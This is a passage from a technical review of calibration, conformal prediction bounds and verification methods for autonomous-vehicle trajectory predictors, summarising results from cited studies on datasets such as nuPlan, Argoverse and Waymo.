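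Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE) often disagree. For Gaussian predictions, ECE is usually the gap between the share of true positions that should fall inside the predicted ellipse and the share that do, averaged over many confidence levels. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) compared three predictors on German motorway traffic. An earlier model, cVMDx, had the lowest ECE, at 0.10, but its NLL was 11.32. The paper's own two versions had ECEs of 0.12 and 0.17 and an NLL of about 0.5. This is probably because ECE depends only on whether a position lies inside an ellipse, so a miss by 50 standard deviations counts the same as a miss by 5. NLL includes the squared distance, which is a hundred times larger for the 50-standard-deviation miss.

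Their two versions also illustrate sharpness for positions. After a further correction (conformal prediction, covered in the next section), the regions of both contained the true position in about 95 per cent of cases, but one version's regions were 19 per cent narrower, which gives the planner more room at the same reliability.

### Correcting a trained predictor

Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can lower their training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments with images, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent during a phase of training in which the test NLL got worse.

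Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the network unchanged and divides its raw scores zₖ by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on the probability calibration set. On one image classifier, this cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. The order of the modes doesn't change, so the top-ranked path is the same.

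In the driveway example, lowering 95 per cent to 60 per cent takes a T of about 7.3. The same T would also lower a correct 99 per cent elsewhere to 65 per cent. If a single T were fitted to all 100,000 predictions, the 200 driveway predictions would barely affect it, and the driveway error would remain. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) describes this pattern in models that recognise what drivers are doing. Temperature scaling improved the overall probabilities, but those for rare activities stayed too high.

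The driveway class therefore needs its own temperature T, fitted on some of its encounters and checked on others. If most of the cars had stopped, a separate T would not be enough, because with two modes no temperature can lower a probability of 95 per cent to below 50. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the scores. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from stated probability to observed frequency, but it needs more data.

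None of these corrections helps the planner identify which cars will stop. After the repair, all 200 driveway cars receive the same probability of 60 per cent, including the 80 that stop. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes more generally that temperature scaling doesn't help to detect errors, because it leaves the ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. Distinguishing the cars requires a better predictor, which means going back to the tuning stage.

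For Gaussians, the equivalent is to multiply the covariance by a constant. The average d² should be 2, so if it is 6, multiplying the covariance by 3 brings the average back to 2. Errors differ with the forecast length, so each time step should have its own factor. In *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), a study of pedestrians, separate temperatures for each forecast length reduced the ECE from 8.6 to 6.4 per cent. Training with slightly blurred target positions worked better, reducing it to 4.6 per cent.

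Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, give each prediction its own temperature. Most of the forecasts they examined were overconfident, but about 14 per cent were too cautious, and a single temperature would make those worse. A small network chooses the temperature from the vehicle's speed and acceleration, the distance to its neighbours, the number of cars nearby and an image of the scene. They also added a term to the predictor's training loss that penalises differences between the stated variance and the squared error.

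### Training for calibration

Other methods work only through the training loss. Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, wanted predictors to be certain when they are accurate and uncertain when they are not. They sort predictions into four groups, by low or high error (L or H) and by certain or uncertain (C or U), and measure the share that match:

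EaU = (n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU)

The additional loss is the negative natural logarithm of a smoothed version of this share. It was tested with two predictors on Shifts, a set of 600,000 vehicle scenes from six locations, with some test scenes unlike the training data. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose by 17 per cent for one predictor (from 0.482 to 0.565) and by 19 per cent for the other. Average displacement error also fell, by 1.7 and 4.7 per cent. This improvement depended on giving three times the weight to predictions that were both accurate and certain. Without that weight, the first predictor's error rose from 1.48 to 1.88 metres.

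Kose and colleagues call the result well calibrated, but they measured whether uncertainty rises with error, not whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A predictor could double all its uncertainties and keep the same correlation. The extra loss can also work against probability calibration, because it rewards the predictor for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. If 60 per cent of cars that look alike pull out and the predictor ranks that path first, it meets this condition in 60 per cent of cases by always being certain and in only 40 per cent by always being uncertain. The extra loss therefore favours certainty, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this. The method may be useful for flagging unreliable forecasts, but the probabilities still need checking afterwards.

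Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, train predictors so that d² follows the chi-squared distribution. They argue that training with NLL can, in practice, produce ellipses that are too small or too large. Their loss compares the distribution of d² across the training examples with the chi-squared curve and adds a term for the error in the predicted mean position. An earlier method minimised d² and made the ellipses too large. Its one-sigma ellipses contained about 74 per cent of the true positions, when they should have contained 39 per cent.

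### Does better calibration improve planning?

Planners often act on a collision risk calculated from the modes, the paths and their spread, and this risk can be wrong even when the mode probabilities are well calibrated. In simulated driving, the system in *CoSel* (2026) had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.008 to 0.013 for its mode probabilities. Yet paths with a calculated risk of 0.75 led to contact with another road user only 57 per cent of the time, while paths with a calculated risk of zero did so 7.1 per cent of the time. When roadside sensors and other vehicles shared their detections, the 7.1 per cent fell to 2.4 per cent, so most of those collisions were with road users that the vehicle had not detected, which adjusting the mode probabilities can't fix.

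Cao and colleagues tested their method with five predictors and two planners on Argoverse, a dataset of real vehicle traffic. They report calibration 22 per cent better than the uncorrected predictor's and 11 per cent better than the best rival correction's. They judged planning by how close the planned path was to the one the human driver took, which is not a direct measure of safety. With one planner, they report planning 46 per cent better than with the uncorrected predictor and 17 per cent better than with the best rival correction. With the other planner, the advantage over that rival was only 6 to 12 per cent.

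The calibration figures are harder to interpret. The formula that Cao and colleagues give counts a true position only if it lies below the limit for the stated probability p in both coordinates. If the errors in the two coordinates are independent, a perfectly calibrated predictor meets both conditions with probability p², not p, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.167. The uncorrected predictors scored between 0.149 and 0.157. As written, the formula can't show that they were overconfident or that a lower score is better. The planning gains don't depend on this formula.

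Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, let the planner drive in simulated traffic that reacted to it. They connected the same planner to two learned predictors and to a simple forecast of constant velocity. These are the results for forecasts of eight seconds:

| Predictor | minADE (m) | NLL | ECE | Driving score |
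|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 5.70 | 1.95 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 | 1,720 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The predictor with the largest displacement error produced the best driving, and ECE was nearly the same for all three. Shah and colleagues conclude that NLL, together with the narrowness of the distributions, predicts planning performance better than displacement error does. This holds for the two learned predictors, but the constant-velocity predictor had by far the worst NLL and still produced better driving than Trajectron++, so a team can't rank predictors by NLL alone.

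They also multiplied HAICU's covariances by factors from one quarter to five. A factor of five lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.64. With smaller covariances, the vehicle made more progress but had less time to collision. The best score, 0.77 at a factor of one third, is within the margin of error of the unscaled result.

The evidence from Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues concerns pedestrians, not vehicles. They trained four predictors with the usual loss and with their own on four sets of recorded pedestrians, then placed a small simulated robot in the crowds. The calibration gap is the average difference between the expected and the observed share of true positions. Some of the results, with the usual loss first:

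| Predictor, scene | Calibration gap | ADE (m) | Reached goal | Route (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 0.157 → 0.060 | 1.14 → 3.25 | 80% → 91% | 15.8 → 20.6 |
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 0.132 → 0.056 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 71% → 85% | 28.1 → 28.5 |
| Social-LSTM, ETH | 0.091 → 0.088 | 2.26 → 1.58 | 86% → 82% | 20.2 → 20.9 |
| DSTIGCN, HOTEL | 0.073 → 0.067 | 0.23 → 0.27 | 94% → 91% | 9.9 → 9.9 |

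The gap shrank by more than 0.05 in eight of the 16 comparisons. The success rate rose in seven of these and stayed level in one. In the other eight comparisons, it rose in three and fell in five, so small gains in calibration brought no consistent benefit. Each scene had only 44 to 108 test runs, so a change of a few percentage points amounts to two or three runs. In the first row, the robot did better even though its predictor's average error had nearly tripled.

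Routes became longer in 15 of the 16 comparisons, usually by less than 2 metres. The exception was the one case in which the calibration gap had grown. Larger, better-calibrated ellipses force the robot to take detours or wait. A car on a main road has less freedom to do either, since needless braking endangers the traffic behind. These pedestrian results don't show how much more often a car would succeed with better calibration, or how much delay that would add.

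## Putting statistical error bounds around predictions

Temperature scaling and similar corrections can improve a predictor's probabilities, but they guarantee nothing about new cases. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for any trained predictor, good or bad, by putting a region around each forecast that contains the true future with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The share of cases in which the region contains the true future is called its coverage. The guarantee requires only one assumption about the data, but it holds on average over all driving, so coverage may be lower in rare scenarios.

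### The algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the method in four steps. For a predicted position three seconds ahead, they are:

1. Choose a score that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position.
2. Calculate the score for n recorded cases that played no part in training, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
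3. Take the score in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. Draw a circle of radius q around every new prediction.

With 99 cases and a 95 per cent target, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 4 metres, every new prediction gets a circle with a 4-metre radius. The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(true position lies in the region) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

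The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases drawn from the same traffic satisfy it. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 95 with 95 per cent probability. This holds however accurate the predictor is, though a poor predictor gets a larger error bound q.

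The usefulness of the regions depends on the score. With plain distance, every forecast gets a circle of the same size. If engineers divide each error by the predicted standard deviation, less certain forecasts get larger circles. For manoeuvres, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the manoeuvre that happened. The region is then a set of manoeuvres, such as "pulls out" alone or both "pulls out" and "stops".

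Like the other checks, the bound needs data that nothing else was fitted to, so a team should reserve part of its probability calibration data for computing the bound.

### How many calibration cases a bound needs

If k is larger than n, there is no kth score and the region is infinite (Binny and Dixit, 2025, *Who Moved My Distribution?*). With 18 cases and a 95 per cent target, k is 19, so no finite bound exists. With 19 cases, k is still 19, and the bound is the largest error seen. In general, a finite bound requires n to be at least 1/α − 1.

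Such a small set gives 95 per cent coverage only on average over all the sets of 19 that a team might have collected. For any one set, the chance that the true coverage is below 95 per cent is 0.95¹⁹, or 38 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the coverage, a team needs more:

| Target coverage | Fewest cases for a finite bound | Fewest cases for 95% confidence in the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
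| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last figure equals the number of failure-free driveway encounters needed for the limit of one in 1,000. The calculation is the same because the largest of n errors is too small a bound only if all n cases happened to avoid the worst cases.

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives a 90 per cent bound a true coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this on driving data. They forecast 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading, then drew 1,000 paths for calibration and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Average coverage was 90.1 per cent, but only 55 per cent of the draws produced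 a bound that reached 90 per cent coverage. Choosing a slightly higher place in the ranking raised that share to almost 100 per cent and increased the radius by only 2.2 metres, from 24.0 to 26.2. Both radii are very large because the forecasting method was crude.

### Bounds for a whole path

For safe planning, the other car must stay within the predicted region for the whole forecast. A three-second forecast sampled ten times a second has 30 steps. If each step had its own 95 per cent circle and the errors were independent, the car would stay inside all 30 only 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰). Real errors along a path tend to grow together, so the true figure would be higher, but separate 95 per cent bounds don't guarantee 95 per cent coverage of the whole path.

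The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted miss rate by the number of steps. For 95 per cent coverage of a whole 30-step path, each step gets a 99.83 per cent bound, so the miss rates add up to at most 5 per cent. The correction counts a path that strays at ten steps as ten misses, which makes the regions larger than necessary. It also needs at least 599 calibration paths, or 29,999 for 99.9 per cent coverage of the whole path.

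A second way is to score each path by its largest error at any step. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to draw a tube of constant radius around the predicted path. This still requires at least 19 paths. But errors three seconds ahead set the radius even half a second ahead, when the car can hardly have moved. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) avoids this by dividing each error by a typical error for that object and forecast time before taking the largest. Engineers must set these typical errors using separate data.

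*Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) presents CopulaCPTS, a method that gives each time step its own bound but accounts for errors that occur together. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities vary together, regardless of how large each one is. The method splits the calibration paths in half. It uses the first half to convert errors from metres into percentiles, which measure how unusual an error of a given size is at each step, and the second half to find which percentiles occur on the same path. An optimiser then searches for the lowest percentile limits, one per step, that keep enough whole paths within all of them, and converts the limits back into metres.

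Sun and Yu proved that the resulting regions cover the whole path at the target rate. On Argoverse, with a 90 per cent target, the Bonferroni regions covered 98.8 per cent of paths with an average area of 396.9, while the copula regions covered 90.2 per cent with an average area of 126.8. The method needs plenty of data for both halves. In a test on COVID-19 case numbers with only 100 calibration series, coverage fell short of the target in one of three trials. A team should also check the coverage on fresh paths, because the optimiser fits the limits as tightly as it can to the second half.

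### An average that hides the critical cases

All of these guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over all cases. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters are critical, and that the regions cover 95.5 per cent of ordinary encounters but only 45 per cent of critical ones. Overall coverage is 0.99 × 95.5 + 0.01 × 45, or 95.0 per cent, so a 95 per cent guarantee holds even though the regions fail in 55 per cent of critical encounters. No method can guarantee the target for every possible input without further assumptions. Running the algorithm separately for each group can guarantee the target within every group, provided the groups are fixed in advance.

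The previous section's invented example had 20,000 predictions, each given a probability of 95 per cent. Of these, 19,000 came true, but only 120 of the 200 for driveway cars did. If each case has two possible manoeuvres and the target is 90 per cent coverage, calibrating on all 20,000 cases gives a region that contains only the favoured manoeuvre. This region covers 95 per cent of cases overall, but only 60 per cent at driveways. Calibrating on the 200 driveway cases alone gives a k of 181. The 181st score is 0.95, so the region includes every manoeuvre with a probability of at least 5 per cent. The planner then has to allow for both "pulls out" and "stops" for every driveway car. Like temperature scaling, this correction doesn't help the planner tell which cars will stop.

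Groups like "cars edging out of driveways" can be identified at the time of the forecast. A team can also calibrate by outcome, using only cars that went on to stop to set the threshold for "stops". Because the outcome isn't known at forecast time, the software tests each manoeuvre against that manoeuvre's own threshold. The prediction region will then include "stops" for at least the target share of the cars that do stop, however rare they are. In the driveway example, this guarantee is more valuable than the group-based one.

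Separate calibration takes more data, because each group must reach the minimum sample size by itself. If critical encounters make up 1 per cent of a natural sample, collecting 19 of them takes about 1,900 encounters, and collecting 999 takes about 100,000. Training often uses up most of the rare examples as well. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) proposes using a description of a class to estimate its threshold when it has no calibration data, but the method's guarantee still holds only on average. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of crash injuries, points out that separate calibration enlarges the regions for hard classes and shrinks them for easy ones, so their average size can rise or fall.

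### Calibrating by driving scenario

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, calibrated separately for four classes of scenario in nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They measured errors in road coordinates, as distance along the route and distance to the side of it, because being five metres further along a lane is a different mistake from being five metres outside it. CopulaCPTS then joined the time steps of the eight-second forecast. These are the results for two targets, with the area averaged over all time steps and modes:

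| Scenario class | Coverage, 90% target | Area (m²) | Coverage, 95% target | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |

Coverage is close to the target in most classes, though lane changes fall slightly short. The problem is the size of the regions, which at intersections average the area of three basketball courts for a 95 per cent target. A path also counts as covered if it stays within the region around any one predicted mode, so a planner relying on this coverage would have to avoid the regions around all of them.

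Shu and colleagues also estimated how much of each forecast is usable. They cut each forecast off where a risk score based on the region's length and width passes 0.8. With an 80 per cent target, which they recommend for this purpose, the usable part lasts 3.9 seconds in normal driving and 1.1 seconds at intersections. With a 95 per cent target, it lasts half a second or less in every class.

Shu and colleagues conclude that calibration by scenario is necessary, but they give no results for a single pooled calibration, so the gain is unknown. The scenario classes are also broad, because they come from nuPlan's labels for what the ego vehicle is doing, such as following a lane. The "roundabout" class consists of pick-up and drop-off areas. A car edging out of a driveway would probably fall under normal driving, where thousands of easy cases could again mask prediction errors on it. The framework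 also includes an online calibrator that would update the regions from roadside sensors, but Shu and colleagues have not tested it.

### Updating the bound as conditions change

A fixed bound fails when traffic changes. When Long and colleagues calibrated on cars driving straight and tested on turning cars, coverage fell to 66.9 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent.

Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, adjust the bound after every prediction instead. A statistical model trained alongside the predictor estimates a standard deviation σ for each forecast, and the region extends q × σ to either side. Once the true path is known, the software updates q:

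new q = old q + η × (share of misses so far − α)

The step size η is proportional to the largest score so far. The regions grow when their miss rate exceeds α and shrink when it falls below α. The aim is a long-run miss rate of α, with no guarantee for any single forecast.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Argoverse with a 90 per cent target. Across four predictors, the updates raised coverage from between 50 and 60 per cent to between 72 and 83 per cent, still below the target. With LaneGCN, the updated bound covered 74.6 per cent and an ordinary fixed conformal bound only 40.2 per cent. The figure for the fixed bound is surprisingly low, since all the recordings come from the same two cities, and may reflect a difference between the two sets of recordings or a problem in the set-up. Negative log-likelihood improved by about a quarter over a rival method, but Huang and colleagues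 do not report the size of the regions in metres, so it is unclear how much larger the regions became to achieve the extra coverage.

Good average coverage over time can also hide failures in critical cases. During an hour of easy driving, the regions rarely miss and q shrinks, so the regions are at their narrowest when a car edges out of a driveway. The update also comes late, because the software can't check a forecast until the forecast period is over.

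### Certifying the clearance of a planned path

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, put the bound around the planner's chosen path. Their quantity is clearance, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other road user over the next four seconds. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A planner generates 15 candidate paths and chooses one.
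2. The software estimates the clearance of that path from the predictions, with a geometric formula that never overstates the gap between two vehicles in given positions.
3. On calibration data, the score is the estimated clearance minus the clearance from the recorded movements of the others.
4. The software takes the usual quantile of these scores and subtracts it from each new estimate. If the result is zero or more, the path receives a certificate.

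Each driving session counts as one case, scored by its worst moment.

Chang and Ahmed compared two estimates of clearance. One uses a single predicted future. The other samples many futures and averages the worst 10 or 30 per cent of the resulting clearances, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They used 300 nuPlan sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing:

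| Estimate | Target coverage | Metres subtracted | Actual coverage | Paths certified | Sessions with a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 90% | 1.43 | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% | 90% | 0.03 | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single future | 95% | 3.66 | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 10% | 95% | 0.24 | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

The 3-centimetre correction is small because averaging the worst futures already builds caution into the estimate, not because the predictor was accurate to 3 centimetres. This caution is better placed because it depends on the scene, whereas the 1.43 metres apply to every path alike. The number of sessions with a false certificate, meaning one given to a path that would have overlapped a road user's recorded position, rose from one to three out of 150. Both counts are too small to compare the two methods, and well within the 10 per cent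 that the guarantee allows.

Chang and Ahmed acknowledge that their guarantee is marginal, so it does not hold separately for a city, a type of scenario or the certified paths alone. When they calibrated each city separately with a single predicted future, the correction ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore. They evaluated only one moment per session, so they did not test the provision for taking the worst of many moments. They also ran a related rule in closed-loop simulation, without conformal correction, and claim no guarantee for it. It changed the planner's choice about 7 per cent of the time and made no clear difference to clearance.

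Allowing a miss in one session out of ten is also a loose target, but a 99.9 per cent certificate would need at least 999 calibration sessions.

### When the data are not exchangeable

Calibrating by session removes the dependence between moments in one drive, but the calibration sessions must still resemble future drives. A new season, a new district or a software update can make them differ. Long and colleagues found almost the same 90th-percentile error in Boston and Singapore (23.9 and 23.7 metres), because their simple forecasts depend on how cars move and hardly on the city, but the change from straight driving to turning had a large effect.

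One way to handle a change from the calibration data is to enlarge the prediction region by an allowance for the expected change. Long and colleagues restored 90 per cent coverage for turning cars this way, but the region's radius rose from 20 to at least 30 metres, and someone has to specify the allowance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same idea to planning when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the calibration data. If the calibration set contains known proportions of rare scenarios, weighting the cases by their real-world frequencies is easier, because it corrects a difference the team already understands.

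The ego vehicle's own driving can also break the assumption. Once its planner uses wider prediction regions, it brakes earlier, other drivers respond differently, and the recordings no longer match the traffic around it. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift. In the Las Vegas crash, the other driver stopped to yield to the robotaxi, so data collected with a more hesitant robotaxi might have contained fewer such stops.

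Binny and Dixit propose driving with the new regions, recording the traffic, recalibrating, and repeating until the regions stop changing. They proved that the regions converge if small changes in them cause even smaller changes in traffic. In simulations with two or three road users, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. Their guarantee applies once the regions have converged. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each round to be safe as well, so they also enlarge the radius in proportion to how much the ego vehicle's plan has changed. This requires a limit on how strongly other road users react, which is plausible for a pedestrian who walks a little faster or slower but harder to defend for a driver at a driveway, who may go or wait depending on a tiny difference in the robotaxi's speed.

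### Wrong classes and regions too wide to use

Separate calibration works only if the software identifies the class correctly. Suppose the regions for driveway cars cover 95 per cent of them, but the software treats one in five as ordinary traffic, where the narrower regions cover only 45 per cent of such cars. Coverage for driveway cars is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45, or 85 per cent. Engineers can instead calibrate on the classes the software assigned, including its mistakes. The guarantee then holds for everything the software labels a driveway car, but not for driveway cars that it labels as something else. When the class is uncertain, the software can use the largest region among the plausible classes.

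Wide regions may leave a planner that must avoid them all with nowhere to go. Sun and Yu show Bonferroni regions that cover every lane of the road, and a circle with a radius of 24 metres would block most junctions. *Predictive Semantic Safety* notes that coverage doesn't ensure that the robot has a feasible response. Stopping isn't always safe either, because of the traffic behind.

Better predictors give smaller regions, and with a certificate for a single planned path, the vehicle doesn't have to avoid every region. In Chang and Ahmed's best result, about one path in eight still failed to get a certificate, so the vehicle needs a safe fallback. Separate classes also let engineers choose where to accept wide regions. In the driveway example, the vehicle meets such a car once every 1,000 miles, so slowing down for each one would cause little delay, but regions that wide in ordinary traffic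 would bring the vehicle to a halt.

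## Verifying the predictor against its specification

Conformal bounds show how large a predictor's errors usually are. To verify a particular version of the predictor, engineers write down what it must do, set the limits, and then accept or reject it. The methods range from tests on recorded scenes to mathematical proofs. Stronger proofs can handle only smaller networks or establish only narrower claims.

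### What a specification can contain

Engineers cannot test the requirement "predict correctly" on a single forecast, because the same past can lead to different futures and they can check predicted probabilities only over many encounters.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) observe in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that part of a neural network's specification lies in its training data, which give the desired output for each input without stating a rule. This part is harder to review, because a reviewer cannot read and object to 250,000 recorded scenes as they could to a traffic rule.

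Engineers therefore specify properties that they can check, some on every output and others only as a rate over many encounters. For the driveway car, with invented numbers, they might write:

| Property | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible paths | A car starting from rest covers at most 13.5 m in 3 s (3 m/s²) | Examine every output |
| Error limit for a scenario class | Badly wrong in at most one driveway encounter in 1,000 | Replay recorded encounters |
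| Stable output | Moving past positions by up to 3 cm changes the probability of "stops" by at most 5 points | Alter the inputs and compare |
| Tolerance of missing inputs | Without a map, "stops" keeps a probability of at least 10% | Remove the map and replay |
| Run time | Forecasts for 50 road users within 0.1 s, every time | Time it on the vehicle's own computer |

Checking whether a predicted path is physically possible doesn't require a recording of what happened next, so the software can also enforce this limit while driving. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) lists the off-road rate among the usual measures. However, a ban on off-road paths would reject correct forecasts, such as those for a car starting in a driveway.

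A run-time limit can rule out accurate predictors. In *TrajPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) timed four pedestrian predictors on a desktop PC. Trajectron++ ran about 52 times a second, while MID, which turns random noise into paths in many small steps, took more than seven seconds per run. MID had the lowest average error of the four on the cases they examined, but it could not have updated its forecasts ten times a second on that machine.

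The scenario classes should separate easy cases from hard ones. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, studied a predictor at road junctions and found that the target's own motion had a relatively strong effect on the error, so a class such as "cars leaving a driveway at under 2 m/s" is probably more useful than "busy streets". Predictions also failed when they moved the predictor to a different set of junctions, which is a reason to set limits by place as well.

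### Recorded scenes sorted by map, traffic and road shape

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ADE and FDE*, propose a test in three layers. They ran a predictor called AgentFormer on 9,041 samples from nuScenes, once with the map and once without it. They then sorted the scenes by the number of road users, and separately by whether the road was straight or curved. These are the average displacement errors:

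| Scenes | With map (m) | Without map (m) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 1 road user | 2.07 | 2.24 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.02 | 2.16 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 9 or more | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Straight road | 1.82 | 1.95 |
| Curved road | 2.26 | 2.43 |

Removing the map raised the average error by only 6 per cent, whereas the error was 24 per cent higher on curved roads than on straight ones. This difference has little effect on the overall average because only about one scene in fifteen was on a curve, judging by how the averages combine. Liu and colleagues interpret the map's effect as dangerous over-reliance on it, and they show scenes in which the predicted paths collide. But an average change of 12 centimetres could equally mean that AgentFormer makes little use of the map.

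The framework defines 16 classes (two map conditions, four traffic densities and two road shapes), but the published results do not combine density with road shape. Liu and colleagues would accept a model for safety-critical use only if it does well in all three layers, which is a certification criterion. They set no numerical limit, so the results cannot show whether AgentFormer meets it.

If a team limits the average error in each class, passing shows that the predictor met those limits on those recordings. It does not show how well the predictor handles rare cases within a class, such as a car edging out of a driveway onto a straight road.

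### Scripted scenarios

A team can also script rare cases and test the predictor on them in simulation. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses Scenic, a programming language in which the tester gives ranges for positions and behaviour instead of fixed values. For example, a tester might specify that a car emerges from a driveway at between 0.5 and 2 m/s and stops somewhere in the first two metres. The VerifAI tool draws particular cases from the script, runs them in the CARLA simulator, scores the predictor, and uses the scores to look for cases in which the predictor does worse.

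Indaheng and colleagues wrote 25 such scripts, drawing on public driving datasets and US statistics on pre-crash situations, and ran five of them on the predictor LaneGCN. LaneGCN missed the other car's end point in 2 to 3 per cent of cases when that car drove roughly straight on or changed lane once. It missed in 31 per cent of cases when the other car turned left across the junction, and in 49 per cent when the ego vehicle turned right at the same time.

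Whether these figures count as a pass depends on the thresholds the user sets. In one of the easier scripts, only 3 per cent of cases were misses but 24 per cent counted as failures, presumably because the test also limited the average and end-point errors. The 49 per cent is not a rate for real junctions, because the search favours cases in which the predictor fails.

Scripted failures are useful because engineers can rerun them and vary one detail at a time. But a pass shows only that the predictor handled the cases the tool sampled from the script, and real drivers may not stop the way scripted drivers do.

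### Faulty inputs

A predictor in a vehicle receives worse data than a predictor on a benchmark. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, reproduced three faults that they had met when running predictors in their own test vehicle: no road map, a road user detected so late that only one observation exists, and a wrong heading. They simulated the last with an error of 90 degrees. They used the Waymo dataset, with 54,903 vehicles and about 8,700 pedestrians and cyclists in the test set, and then retrained a separate version of each predictor for each fault. The figures are minADE in metres:

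| Predictor | Intact data | No map | One observation | Heading off by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| MotionCNN, retrained | – | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 |
| MultiPath++, retrained | – | 1.81 | 2.40 | 1.31 |

The heading error is so damaging because the software rotates the whole scene to match the road user's heading before passing it to the network. With a wrong heading, both learned predictors did far worse than a constant-velocity prediction, which uses none of the three inputs.

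Retraining almost eliminated the effect of the heading error, but Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues trained and tested on the same 90-degree error, so their results don't show how the retrained networks would handle an error of 45 degrees. They conclude that training on known faults gives no assurance about unforeseen ones, and that nobody can list every fault in advance. They also found many cases in which removing an input improved a predictor's performance, and suspect that the networks had not learned the true relationships in the data.

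Hagenus and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and report that altering the inputs is the most common way to test and improve robustness, and that training on altered data tends to worsen predictions on unaltered data. The benchmark only partly supports the second claim. Error on unaltered data fell in four of its eight retrained networks and rose by up to 16 per cent in the other four.

### Worst-case inputs

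Random faults seldom hit a network's weakest point, so some researchers search for it. An adversarial attack repeatedly makes small changes to the recorded past in whichever direction increases the prediction error most. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo et al., 2026) applied such attacks to vehicles by changing the car's past acceleration and steering, so that the altered motion was still drivable. The limit on the change was at least 0.25 metres.

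In recordings of German roundabouts where a car tries to enter in front of the ego vehicle, the 0.25-metre attack raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while the error of another predictor, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. A team comparing the two by their accuracy without the attack would have chosen Trajectron++, even though it was more vulnerable to the attack.

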